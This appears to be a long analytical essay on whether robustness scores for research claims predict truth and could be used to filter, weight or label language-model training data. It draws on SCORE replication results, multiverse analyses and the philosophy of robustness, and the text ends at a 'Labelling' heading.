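Language models have a lot of background knowledge. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) concludes that their forecasts of experimental results are already useful, even without internet access. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 psychology experiments as if they were participants, then checked whether the original effect appeared in the answers. In one of the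 better runs, the simulation was correct for 8 of the 11 studies it could handle, one more than if it had predicted that every study would replicate. The models were small or are now old, so newer ones may do better. But even a perfect forecast that noise slows people down would not show whether experiment A's data support the claim under other time limits.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models weigh evidence in biology in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built 96,000 cases, each with a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment the model never sees, and half the hypotheses are true.

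Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were no better than if they had always answered 50%, because their stated probabilities were systematically too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on cases with known answers. The best version had an AUC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177. Developers could try training a model to predict robustness in the same way, but they would have far fewer examples. Igoe and colleagues used 32,000 cases for each area of biology, while Gao and Xiao analysed 324 papers.

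When Igoe and colleagues trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed fairly well calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. In the third round of the Challenge, ranking mostly held up but calibration slipped. Base rates may explain the difference. Half of the hypotheses were true in every area of biology, so a model's general level of confidence could carry over to a new area, whereas the replication rate in the Challenge fell from 55% to 46%. Anyone using a robustness score across many subjects would need to check both calibration and ranking in each.

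### Claims that come without statistics

A claim about history, law or bicycle repair usually has no p-value, but it still depends on premises. A program could test them as follows.

1. List the premises behind the conclusion, including unstated ones.
2. Write plausible alternatives to each premise.
3. Replace one premise with an alternative, leave the others alone and ask a language model whether the conclusion still follows.
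4. Calculate the share of changes that the conclusion survives.

Suppose a historian argues that a stone bridge was standing before 1750 because a letter of 1748 mentions crossing it. The program tries four changes. The conclusion still follows if the letter was misdated and is really from 1749, but not if it is from 1758, if the writer crossed an older wooden bridge on the same site, or if the letter is a forgery. The conclusion survives one of the four changes, so the score is 25%. If the historian also has a mason's bill from 1746 for finishing the stone bridge, the conclusion survives all four.

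The program must look for assumptions that the two documents share. If both came from one collector with a reputation for forgery, changing one assumption would undermine both. The program also has to decide which alternatives are plausible, the same problem as who chooses the specifications in a grid. A simple count gives a forged letter the same weight as a misread date, even if forgery is much less likely.

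Legal arguments suit this method fairly well because lawyers often state their premises. A ruling with two separate grounds can survive the loss of one, while a conviction that depends on a single eyewitness may not. Consistency between a witness's statements is another clue, but experts disagree about how much it reveals, according to *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*

Everyday advice can be fragile because it is more incomplete than false. For example, "If your chain skips, replace it" fails if the gears are badly adjusted, and adding "if the gears are correctly adjusted" would make it more robust. A useful program would record the missing condition as well as lower the score.

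There seems to be no published test of this procedure as a measure of robustness. One of the methods in the SCORE machine systems did parse the structure of arguments, and those systems failed to predict replication. Igoe and colleagues tested a related skill, how far a model's belief moves when it sees one more piece of evidence. If $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are the model's probabilities before and after the $k$th piece, the weight that the model gives to it is

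$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - \log\frac{p_{k-1}}{1-p_{k-1}}.$$

A move from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four. If such moves are justified, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be four times as high as after evidence that leaves the belief unchanged. Igoe and colleagues found that models' beliefs moved further than the outcomes justified, and that their answers depended on the order of the evidence. In the drug experiments, the models gave too little weight to drugs that work the same way as the one in the hypothesis. On average, though, their beliefs moved in the right direction. A model might therefore correctly identify that a premise matters but overestimate how much.

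Random variation is another problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of language models as graders, found that one model repeated its grade for an item only 41% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If a model's verdict on the bridge can change when the argument hasn't, a different verdict after an alteration is weak evidence that the alteration caused it. The program should therefore ask about the original argument several times and count only the changes that exceed this variation. Replacing real names with invented ones would also help, so that the model can't recall whether the conclusion is true.

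### The fragility of a model's own belief

A similar-sounding test measures how easily a language model abandons an answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, including one about which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong name, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

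Xu and colleagues propose *neighbour-consistency belief* as a way to predict which answers will hold. They ask the model the target question $q^*$ and $m$ related questions $q_i$, each many times, and calculate

$$S = \hat p(q^*) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat p(q_i)^{1/m},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers. If the model always gets the target right and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, $S$ is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4}$, or 0.6. Answers with high scores were more stable. When other agents put pressure on one of the models, Qwen2.5, its accuracy fell by 16 points on the questions in the top 35% of scores and by 26 points on those in the bottom 35%.

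Neighbour consistency measures how firmly a model holds a belief, which can differ from how well the evidence supports the claim. A model trained on many websites about experiment A could answer every related question in line with the experiment's claim and resist all contradiction, even though the claim is fragile. The same model might drop experiment B's sturdier result at the first challenge if few websites mentioned it. A robustness score based on neighbour consistency would therefore probably favour popular claims. The formula also counts *correct* answers, so somebody has to know the truth before calculating it. It could still help later to test how firmly a trained model holds claims that other methods found robust.

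### How authors could game the score

*The many worlds of analysis* describes an imbalance in which authors have the data and can see how sensitive their results are, while readers see only what the authors choose to publish. Gao and Xiao likewise point out that a conventional robustness section covers only the alternatives the authors decided to examine.

In experiment A, five of the eleven specifications give a significant result. The author could truthfully publish the main t-test and list the other four as robustness checks: a rank test, the exclusion of the first volunteer, both changes together, and both combined with a stricter limit of 1,500 ms. A program that calculated the share of published checks that passed would give A 100%, the same as B.

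Style is even easier to manipulate. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) suggests that researchers whose studies fail to replicate may write more persuasively. A program could learn to mark down persuasive prose, but authors who knew this could ask a language model to rewrite their papers in a cautious tone and add a paragraph on limitations, without changing the analysis. Their scores would rise, while a careful researcher who wrote with enthusiasm might be marked down. Companies and campaigners would have similar reasons to rewrite their web pages if pages with higher scores had more influence on what language models learn.

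Scores based on reported numbers are somewhat harder to manipulate. Authors sometimes adjust an analysis until p falls from 0.06 to 0.049, which earns full credit under a score that only checks for significance. Vu and Faridani estimate that the chance of replication is nearly the same at both values, so the adjustment would barely raise a score based on their curve. An author who searched through hundreds of models for a much smaller p-value could still raise the score a lot.

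A checklist written by people other than the authors could help with selective reporting. For reaction-time experiments, it might ask for the result under limits of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 ms. Experiment A's author would then have to report the 1,000 ms result or leave a visible gap. Such gaps would be common at first, since finance authors said nothing about 42% of the choices that most threatened their claims. A program should treat the gaps as missing information rather than proof of fragility. Authors could also fill them with false statements. To deter this, developers could run full grids on a random sample of the claims whose data are available. Checking 10,000 claims at $55 each would cost $550,000, and the results would also show how well the text-based scores predict the share supported.

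## Whether robust claims are more often true

A program that perfectly predicted each claim's share supported would be useful in training only if robust claims are true more often than fragile ones. The usual reason for thinking they are is that when several analyses reach the same conclusion, either it is true or they all erred in the same direction, which seems unlikely. How unlikely this is depends on whether the analyses can err independently.

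### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an analysis supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one supporting analysis multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. This would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

A second analysis that errs independently of the first is worth just as much again. Both support a true claim with probability 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.09, so together they multiply the odds by 7.1, and the probability rises to 88%. But if the second analysis shares all the errors of the first, it will always agree with it, and the odds still rise by only 2.7. In between, if the two verdicts have a correlation of $c$ among true claims and also among false ones, the factor is

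$$\frac{0.8c + 0.64(1-c)}{0.3c + 0.09(1-c)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5 it is 3.7, much closer to the value for one analysis than to the value for two.

Specifications that use the same data usually share most of their errors. Suppose noise has no effect on response times, but an unlucky draw of volunteers produces a significant slowdown anyway. If a second specification's test statistic has a 0.9 correlation with the first's, the second specification will also show a significant slowdown about 60% of the time. An experiment with new volunteers would show one 2.5% of the time. A multiverse analysis is therefore a poor way to detect an unlucky sample.

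A small chance of a flaw that affects every analysis also limits how much agreement can raise the odds that a claim is true. Suppose 5% of studies have a fault, such as a broken instrument, that makes every analysis support the claim whether or not it is true. In the other 95%, the analyses err independently at the rates above. The table shows how much those odds rise when all the analyses support the claim.

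| Analyses that all agree | Errors fully independent | 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 51 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 3.0 |
| 20 | over 300 million | 1.2 |

The last column rises and then falls. Ten analyses that each miss a true claim 20% of the time will all support it only 11% of the time, so unanimity increasingly suggests the fault. This decline would be weaker in a multiverse analysis, where overlapping specifications make unanimity common. But because of the fault, at least 5% of false claims will still get unanimous support, so unanimity can never multiply the odds that a claim is true by more than 20, however large the grid.

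### The dispute over Levins's robust theorems

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar problem since Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) asked why agreement among false models should be evidence of anything. If biologists knew that one of the models was true, they could trust any result that all of them imply. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether one is true, it is unclear why the shared result should be true. The models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of anything in nature.

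For example, a physicist could write a hundred models of falling objects, with different weights, shapes and strengths of gravity, and leave air out of all of them. Every model would imply that a feather and a hammer dropped together land at the same time. That result would be robust across the models but false outdoors on Earth, where air slows the feather more than the hammer.

Orzack and Sober also questioned the word "independent". Two rival models contradict each other, so they aren't logically independent, and it is unclear what statistical independence between models would mean. They worried that Levins was proposing a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

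Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied by dividing each model into a core $C$ shared by all the models and a part $V_i$ that varies. If $C$ combined with each of $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_n$ implies the result $R$, and these parts cover all the reasonable possibilities, then $R$ follows from $C$ alone. Observation still has to support the core. On this account, robustness shows which assumptions a result does not depend on, so biologists know which ones to test. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, also defended Levins and called robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

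Levins's reply seems right, and it applies well to a multiverse analysis. The core is the data and the study's design, while the specifications vary. If the share supported is 100%, the conclusion follows from the data and design under every listed choice. That result gives no reason to trust the data or design, so it can't answer Orzack and Sober's objection when those are in doubt.

The philosopher James Woodward (2006), in *Some Varieties of Robustness*, argued that people use "robustness" to mean several different things. *Measurement robustness* means that different procedures give the same value. For example, early in the twentieth century, physicists estimated the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas from the jiggling of small particles, from radioactivity and from the blue of the sky, and got similar answers. This agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence if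 no such number existed. *Inferential robustness* means that one dataset supports a conclusion under different assumptions, as in Leamer's work. *Derivational robustness* means that different models imply the same result, as in Levins's work. *Causal robustness* means that a cause keeps having its effect when the surrounding conditions change.

Woodward argued that a good reason for trusting one kind of robustness may not apply to another. The argument from coincidence is strong for measurement robustness, because the instruments have little in common, but much weaker for inferential robustness, which is the kind measured by the share supported.

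Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) offered a way to judge agreement between checks without requiring them to be independent. A new check is valuable if it can test a rival explanation that the earlier checks had not ruled out. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. He then saw that particles of powdered glass and minerals jiggled too, which ruled out the idea that the motion came from living particles. Looking at more pollen would not have ruled this out.

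In Experiment B, suppose a reader gives a 50% chance that noise slowed the volunteers, a 25% chance that a few extreme responses produced the result, and a 25% chance that the volunteers were just tired by the second trial. Each check has a 90% chance of supporting the claim, unless it tests for the explanation that is actually correct, in which case the chance is 10%.

| Checks that the claim passes | Probability that noise slows people |
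|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A rank test, aimed at extreme responses | 64% |
| The rank test and another check aimed at extreme responses | 66% |
| The rank test and a new experiment with the trials in random order | 90% |

The second check on extreme responses adds almost nothing because the first had already made that explanation unlikely. The new experiment adds a lot because it is the only check that could have detected tiredness. A robustness score based on Schupbach's idea would give more weight to checks that could detect a rival explanation that is still plausible, instead of counting all specifications equally. This score would be harder to automate because a person or program would first have to list the rival explanations.

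### Robust but false

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos had gone about 730 km through the Earth, from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector in Italy, and arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

The OPERA team had spent months looking for mistakes. Some critics suspected the statistical analysis, which estimated departure times from long pulses of particles. CERN then sent very short pulses, which made that part of the analysis unnecessary, and twenty neutrinos again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early. But a few months later the team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal, and a clock that ran slightly fast. After they corrected for both, the neutrinos were no faster than light. Another detector in the same laboratory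 also found no early arrival.

Every analysis used times that depended on the same fibre, so changing the statistics could not have revealed the problem. Using short pulses ruled out one rival explanation but did not test the faulty connection. An inspection of the equipment exposed the error.

In social science, the shared flaw is more often in the study's design, as in the management paper where Gao and Xiao found an "effect" that came before its supposed cause. A *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there should be none, can catch some false claims that are robust because of such a flaw, but only if someone thinks of the right placebo.

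### Fragile but true

In 1953 the geochemist Clair Patterson used a new technique to date the Earth at 4.5 billion years, which was 1.2 billion years older than previous estimates, as The New York Times (2026) recounts in an article about SCORE. Patterson later recalled that very able critics had tried hard to prove the number wrong, but they failed, and it still stands.

Earlier estimates relied on lead in ores from the Earth, and nobody knew exactly what mixture of lead the planet had started with. Patterson took the starting mixture from an iron meteorite, on the assumption that meteorites and the Earth had formed from the same material at about the same time. The conclusion depended heavily on that assumption, and the assumption was right. A score that counted the available methods equally would have given the claim a very low mark in 1953. (These were different methods with different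 data, so the case is only an analogy to a grid of specifications.)

The same thing can easily happen within one dataset. Suppose a drug helps patients, but doctors give it mainly to the sickest, so those who take it die more often. An analyst can see the benefit only by controlling for how sick the patients were, counting time from the first dose, and leaving out people who had taken the drug before. If each choice has two options and the grid includes every combination, only one specification in eight gets all three right. The true claim then has a share supported of about 12%, and the false claim that the drug is harmful could have a much higher one.

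An expert who knew that the other seven specifications were wrong would remove them from the grid, and the true claim would then look robust. Fragility is therefore good evidence against a claim only when the scorers can't tell which specifications are better. In social science they often can't, but a program that fills a grid with options from published papers could easily include a known mistake among the reasonable alternatives.

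How a claim fails also matters. If many specifications reverse the sign of the estimate, that seems a good reason to doubt the claim. If the estimates stay about the same size and only lose significance, as may happen when an analyst drops part of the sample, there may just be too little data. The share of specifications that support the claim doesn't distinguish these failures, so it would probably be better to record them separately.

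### What SCORE found

The direct way to settle the question would be to compare the robustness of many claims known to be true with that of many known to be false. Nobody has sorted most research claims into true and false, so researchers use replication as a substitute.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications used either new data or existing data that the original researchers had not used. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. For another 10% of the papers, the replications gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

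SCORE also measured reproducibility and robustness, and Abatayo and colleagues compared these with replicability and with each other. The three correlations were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 would mean that two measures rank claims identically and 0 that they are unrelated. The abstract of *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* doesn't match the values to pairs of measures, so any of them could be the correlation between robustness and replicability.

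The difference matters a great deal. The table shows what each value would imply if half of all claims were robust and half replicated.

| Correlation between robustness and replicability | Robust claims that replicate | Fragile claims that replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% |
| −0.04 | 48% | 52% |
| −0.23 | 38.5% | 61.5% |

In the first case, a robustness score would be moderately useful for predicting replication. In the second it would be useless, and in the third, more robust claims would replicate less often. All three values are imprecise. SCORE tested the robustness of 100 claims, so at most 100 could have had both a robustness result and a replication result. With 100 claims, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 would run from about 0.11 to 0.47, and with 50, from about 0.02 to 0.53.

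Abatayo and colleagues warn that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because SCORE chose claims for robustness testing partly based on whether they had reproduced. Of the 100 studies that Aczel and colleagues used, 91 had passed a reproduction test and nobody had attempted one for the other nine. None of the studies was known to have failed, so we can learn little from them about whether robust claims reproduce more often.

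The same selection may have affected the link between robustness and replicability. Results that come from coding errors will often fail both tests, so removing them would make the link look weaker than it is in the literature as a whole. The size of this effect is unknown.

Other comparisons in SCORE also give little support to the idea that every test detects the same underlying quality. Education had the highest replication rate of any discipline, at 63%, and the lowest reproducibility rate, at 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate, at 43%, and nearly the highest reproducibility rate, at 70%. These figures are uncertain, since the replication rate for education comes from only 13 papers. Other possible indicators of credibility typically had a correlation of only 0.08 with the three measures. A robustness score for training data would be a broadly applicable shortcut to judging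 research, and the Center for Open Science concluded in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that such shortcuts are unlikely.

### How well replication stands in for truth

A weak link between robustness and replication would be less worrying if replication were a poor test of truth. Tyner and colleagues caution that the success or failure of a single replication doesn't show whether a claim is true.

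Real effects can fail to replicate because they are smaller than the original study suggested. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, but the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and only 0.10 in the replications. At the replications' median sample size of 545 participants, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 65% of the time, so about a third of real effects of that size would be counted as failed replications.

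The share of papers that replicated also depends on the definition of success, ranging from 29% to 75% across the thirteen definitions Tyner and colleagues applied. The highest figure came from pooling the original result with the new one, so an exaggerated original result counts toward its own replication. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined these definitions in simulations and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often can't settle whether an effect replicated. Pooling methods that correct for bias in the original study rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59% to 81% of the SCORE pairs. More than half of the claims may therefore reflect some effect, though often a much smaller one than reported.

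Even when a new finding clearly contradicts an old one, it can remain unclear which is right. In 1976 archaeologists found a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile and dated it to about 14,500 years ago. The New York Times reports that almost fifty years passed before an independent team checked the site. In 2026 that team dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new date.

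A false claim can replicate if the new study repeats the old flaw, and it can be robust for the same reason. Through the 1980s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took oestrogen after menopause, and a 1991 review by Stampfer and Colditz put their risk at about half that of other women. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women, found that oestrogen combined with progestin raised the risk by 29%. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found no clear effect. One likely reason for the earlier results is that women who chose to take hormones were already healthier and better off, and studying new samples of women did not remove that difference.

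Robustness tests and replications also catch different errors. Aczel and colleagues point out that a replication intentionally repeats the original analysis, so it can confirm a result that appears only under that analysis. A multiverse analysis would expose that dependence but often miss an unlucky sample, which a replication is good at exposing. They suggest combining the two. If a claim holds under one analysis and fails under another, and the same split appears in each new dataset, the choice of analysis matters. If the split changes at random, it was probably noise.

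If robustness and replication are both positively correlated with truth and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with truth, so it should be small but positive. A negative correlation would need another explanation, such as a feature of studies that makes them more robust but harder to replicate. There is a hint of such a feature in SCORE. Experiments were more robust to re-analysis than observational studies, but the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data, which were common in psychology, and only from 0.13 to 0.10 in replications that used existing data. The two groups of replications had similar success rates, at 48% and 51%, so the larger drop in effect size alone would not explain a correlation of −0.23.

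Robustness may also partly reflect the strength of the original result, since claims with larger published t-statistics tended to have higher robustness scores in Gao and Xiao's finance study. To find out whether a robustness score adds information beyond the p-value, researchers would need to compare robust and fragile claims with similar p-values and see which replicate more often.

### A working estimate

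Nobody has measured how much more often true claims are robust than false ones, so we can only work out the effects on a language model by assuming a value. Suppose two thirds of true claims and one third of false claims are robust. Among 300 true and 300 false claims, 200 true and 100 false ones would be robust. A robust claim would then be true with probability 200/300, or 0.67, and a fragile one with probability 0.33.

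These probabilities depend on how plausible the claims were before anyone tested their robustness. Learning that a claim is robust doubles the odds that it is true, and learning that it is fragile halves them.

| Probability before the test | If the claim is robust | If the claim is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |

A fragile claim with strong support from other evidence can be as likely to be true as a robust claim that started at even odds. A model that judged the two only by robustness would wrongly rate the robust claim as more likely to be true.

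With even odds, the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between robustness and truth. This may be optimistic, since it is slightly above 0.30, the highest of SCORE's three correlations among reproducibility, robustness and replicability. But replication is an imperfect test of truth, and its errors can make a real link look weaker. If 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones replicated, and the errors were unrelated to robustness, a correlation of 0.33 with truth would produce a correlation of only 0.20 with replication, and an observed 0.30 would correspond to 0.50 with truth. Flaws that make false claims both robust and replicable would have the opposite effect, making the link look stronger than it is. If SCORE's value for robustness and replicability is −0.04 or −0.23, the example's correlation is probably much too high.

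The example also assumes that someone has measured robustness directly. For most claims, a program would have to estimate it from text. Suppose the program labels half of the claims robust, and its labels correlate at 0.5 with measured robustness and are related to truth only through that correlation. Their correlation with truth would be only 0.17, and a claim labelled robust would be true 58% of the time instead of 67%.

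## How a robustness score could enter training

Without a robustness score, pretraining pushes a language model towards frequency matching, however many answers a question has. If answer $k$ has frequency $q_k$ in the text and the model gives it probability $s_k$, the average penalty splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log s_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{s_k}.$$

The first part depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second part is never negative, because $\log x \le x - 1$ gives $\sum_k q_k \log (s_k/q_k) \le \sum_k (s_k - q_k) = 0$. The second part is zero only when every $s_k$ equals $q_k$, so the model minimises its penalty by reproducing the frequencies in the text.

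Suppose nine documents repeat experiment A's claim that noise slows people down, and one denies it. Under the working estimate that fragility halves the odds, a reader who started at even odds would give the claim a probability of 33% after learning that it was fragile. A model that gave 33% would have an average penalty of 1.03 on these documents, compared with 0.33 for a model that gave 90%, so training would push the first model towards 90%.

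The derivation assumes that nothing else helps the model tell the documents apart. In practice, a model can learn that journals give one answer and forums another, and respond according to how a question is phrased. It might also favour an answer that fits patterns it has learned elsewhere, which could give true claims an advantage.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Krestnikov tested for such an advantage by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced for a problem. If the model gives the correct solution probability $c$ and the wrong ones probabilities $f_1$ to $f_n$, the correct solution's share is

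$$\frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}.$$

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. The more common test, whether the correct solution beats one particular wrong one, is misleading. If the error can take ten forms, a frequency-matching model might give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution would beat every wrong one.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The preference looked much stronger on the common test, where the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons. Smaller models showed no preference on this collection, but on a second collection the preference appeared starting at 12 million parameters.

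The preference for correct solutions disappeared when the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule. The correct solution's share was then between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. A share below half doesn't mean that the models preferred the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also showed no preference, and neither did models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for example, "Japan" consistently replaced "France".

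The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution. It left the correct version with 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models were also small and learned mostly from mathematical text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. A large model might reject a false rule because it conflicts with other things the model has learned.

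The difference between random and consistent errors matters for research claims. If one website misprints 21 ms as 12 ms, the error is random, and correct copies elsewhere will outnumber it. If a whole field uses a time limit that creates a false effect, its papers will all contain the same error, and so will the magazines and websites that cite them. Krestnikov's results suggest that training on more of this text would not remove the error.

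### Named sources and repetition

Perhaps a model could guard against unreliable claims by taking their sources into account. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, respond to sources named in their prompts. Each model was given two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables came from different invented sources and disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth.

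Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. These preferences might help a model find reliable information, but they favour reputation and popularity, which a robustness score is supposed to leave out.

When the prompt contained the government's table once and a social media user's table twice, every model switched from the government's version to the user's. Repeating the table shifted the models' answers by an average of 30 percentage points when both copies came from the same user, and by 34 points when they came from different users. A single table that named both users shifted the answers by only 6 points, so the models were mostly responding to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

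Instructions to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained one of the smaller models to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

Models can also fail to use what they know about sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found that the models they tested could identify the more trustworthy sources. Yet when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model repeated that document's answer more than 35% of the time, despite instructions to ignore such documents. Models that reasoned step by step did better, and newer models may have improved further.

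Scoring documents by how well they agree with one another would not solve the problem. *CrEst* (2025) describes a system that scores retrieved documents this way, and states that it can fail when more than half of them are unreliable.

### What the developer can change

A developer could use robustness scores in at least four ways. The table shows what each would do to a web page that repeats experiment A's claim.

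| Method | What the model would train on |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing, because the developer deletes the page |
| Weighting | "Noise slows people's responses", with a smaller effect on the model than other text |
| Labelling | "Robustness: low. Noise slows people's responses" |
| Rewriting | "An article about ten volunteers claims that noise slows people's responses" |

### Filtering

Filtering is the simplest method, and developers already use it to remove low-quality text, but its benefits may shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each filter kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version and measured how well the models predicted new text.

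The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the full sample after enough training. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because these pages still show which words tend to appear together.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole archive would outperform training on text selected by one widely used filter at about $10^{30}$ computing operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so filters should remain useful for some time. Their results also concern junk, which a large model can learn to keep separate from normal text. But they expect a model to learn a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen", if the statement appears often enough in its training data.

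They argue that such errors are rare. For each astronomy exam question, they found an average of 2.03 web pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. But exam questions are about settled facts, and contradictions are probably more common among recent or disputed research findings.

Mohri and colleagues also work out when a filter helps with contradictory text. Suppose a share $p$ of the relevant documents give the correct answer, and the filter keeps a fraction $a$ of the correct documents and $b$ of the incorrect ones. The correct share then becomes

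$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

This is higher than $p$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. If the filter keeps two thirds of true claims and one third of false ones, as in the working estimate, it raises the correct share from 50% to 67%, but from 95% to only 97%. In either case it discards a third of the correct documents. Filtering by robustness therefore makes most sense for disputed subjects.

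If a robustness score were used to filter training data, documents that repeat the same claim would all get the same score, so the filter would keep all of them or none. If a true claim wrongly got a low score, the model might never see it. Deleting every page that mentions a fragile claim would also delete the re-analysis that showed it was fragile.

A filter may also select for something other than robustness. Many developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of high-quality texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages with the highest scores. *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) found that this generally improved models' results on school science questions, but often didn't make them better at predicting the high-quality texts. With some choices of high-quality text, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted those texts worse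 than models trained on unfiltered pages.

The classifier's formula explains why. If it works perfectly, it gives a page $x$ the score

$$\frac{p_{\text{high}}(x)}{p_{\text{high}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{high}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in the high-quality set and on the web. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike most of the web, even if it is not very typical of the high-quality set. Nait Saada and colleagues concluded that the score mainly reflects similarity of style or subject.

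A robustness filter could easily have the same fault. If a developer trained it to distinguish robust papers from web pages, it would mostly learn to recognize the style of a paper. Training it on robust and fragile claims from the same field and journals would be better, because style would be less useful for telling them apart. But few scored papers are available for training so far.

### Weighting

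Instead of deleting a document, a developer can reduce its effect on the model. If document $i$ has weight $w_i$, training minimises

$$-\sum_i w_i \log P(\text{document}_i).$$

A document with a weight of 0.5 changes the model about half as much as usual each time it appears. By the same derivation as before, the model's best answer is the *weighted* share of documents. If nine documents with weight $w$ assert a claim and one with weight 1 denies it, the weighted share asserting it is $9w/(9w + 1)$.

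| Weight of each document that asserts the claim | Probability the model learns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.056 | 33% |
| 0 (the same as filtering) | 0% |

Halving the weight of the nine documents hardly matters, because together they still outweigh the one. To lower the claim's probability to 33%, the developer has to divide their weight by 18, or by 198 if 99 documents asserted the claim. A weight based only on robustness would therefore leave popular fragile claims with high probabilities.

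One solution is to merge the copies first. If all nine documents repeat the same experiment, the developer can give them a combined weight of 1, so the claim and its denial start at 50% each. Halving the claim's weight then gives 0.5/1.5, or 33%, which is what the working estimate implies. This requires a program that can recognise the same claim in different words and trace it to its source. If the nine documents described separate experiments, merging them would discard real evidence.

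The most relevant evidence that weighting would work comes from Krestnikov, who varied how often a consistent false rule appeared. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Doubling a document's weight is much like including it twice, so changing the weights should have a similar effect. But this is an inference from small mathematical models, and Mohri and colleagues used no weights in their experiments.

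Weighting a whole document is also crude, because a page about experiment A may contain a good explanation of how to measure reaction times. The developer could instead reduce the weight of only the sentences that state the fragile claim. Even then, the model would have no way to learn whether a claim was less likely because the evidence was fragile or because few people had written about it, and it could not explain the difference to a user.

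### Labelling

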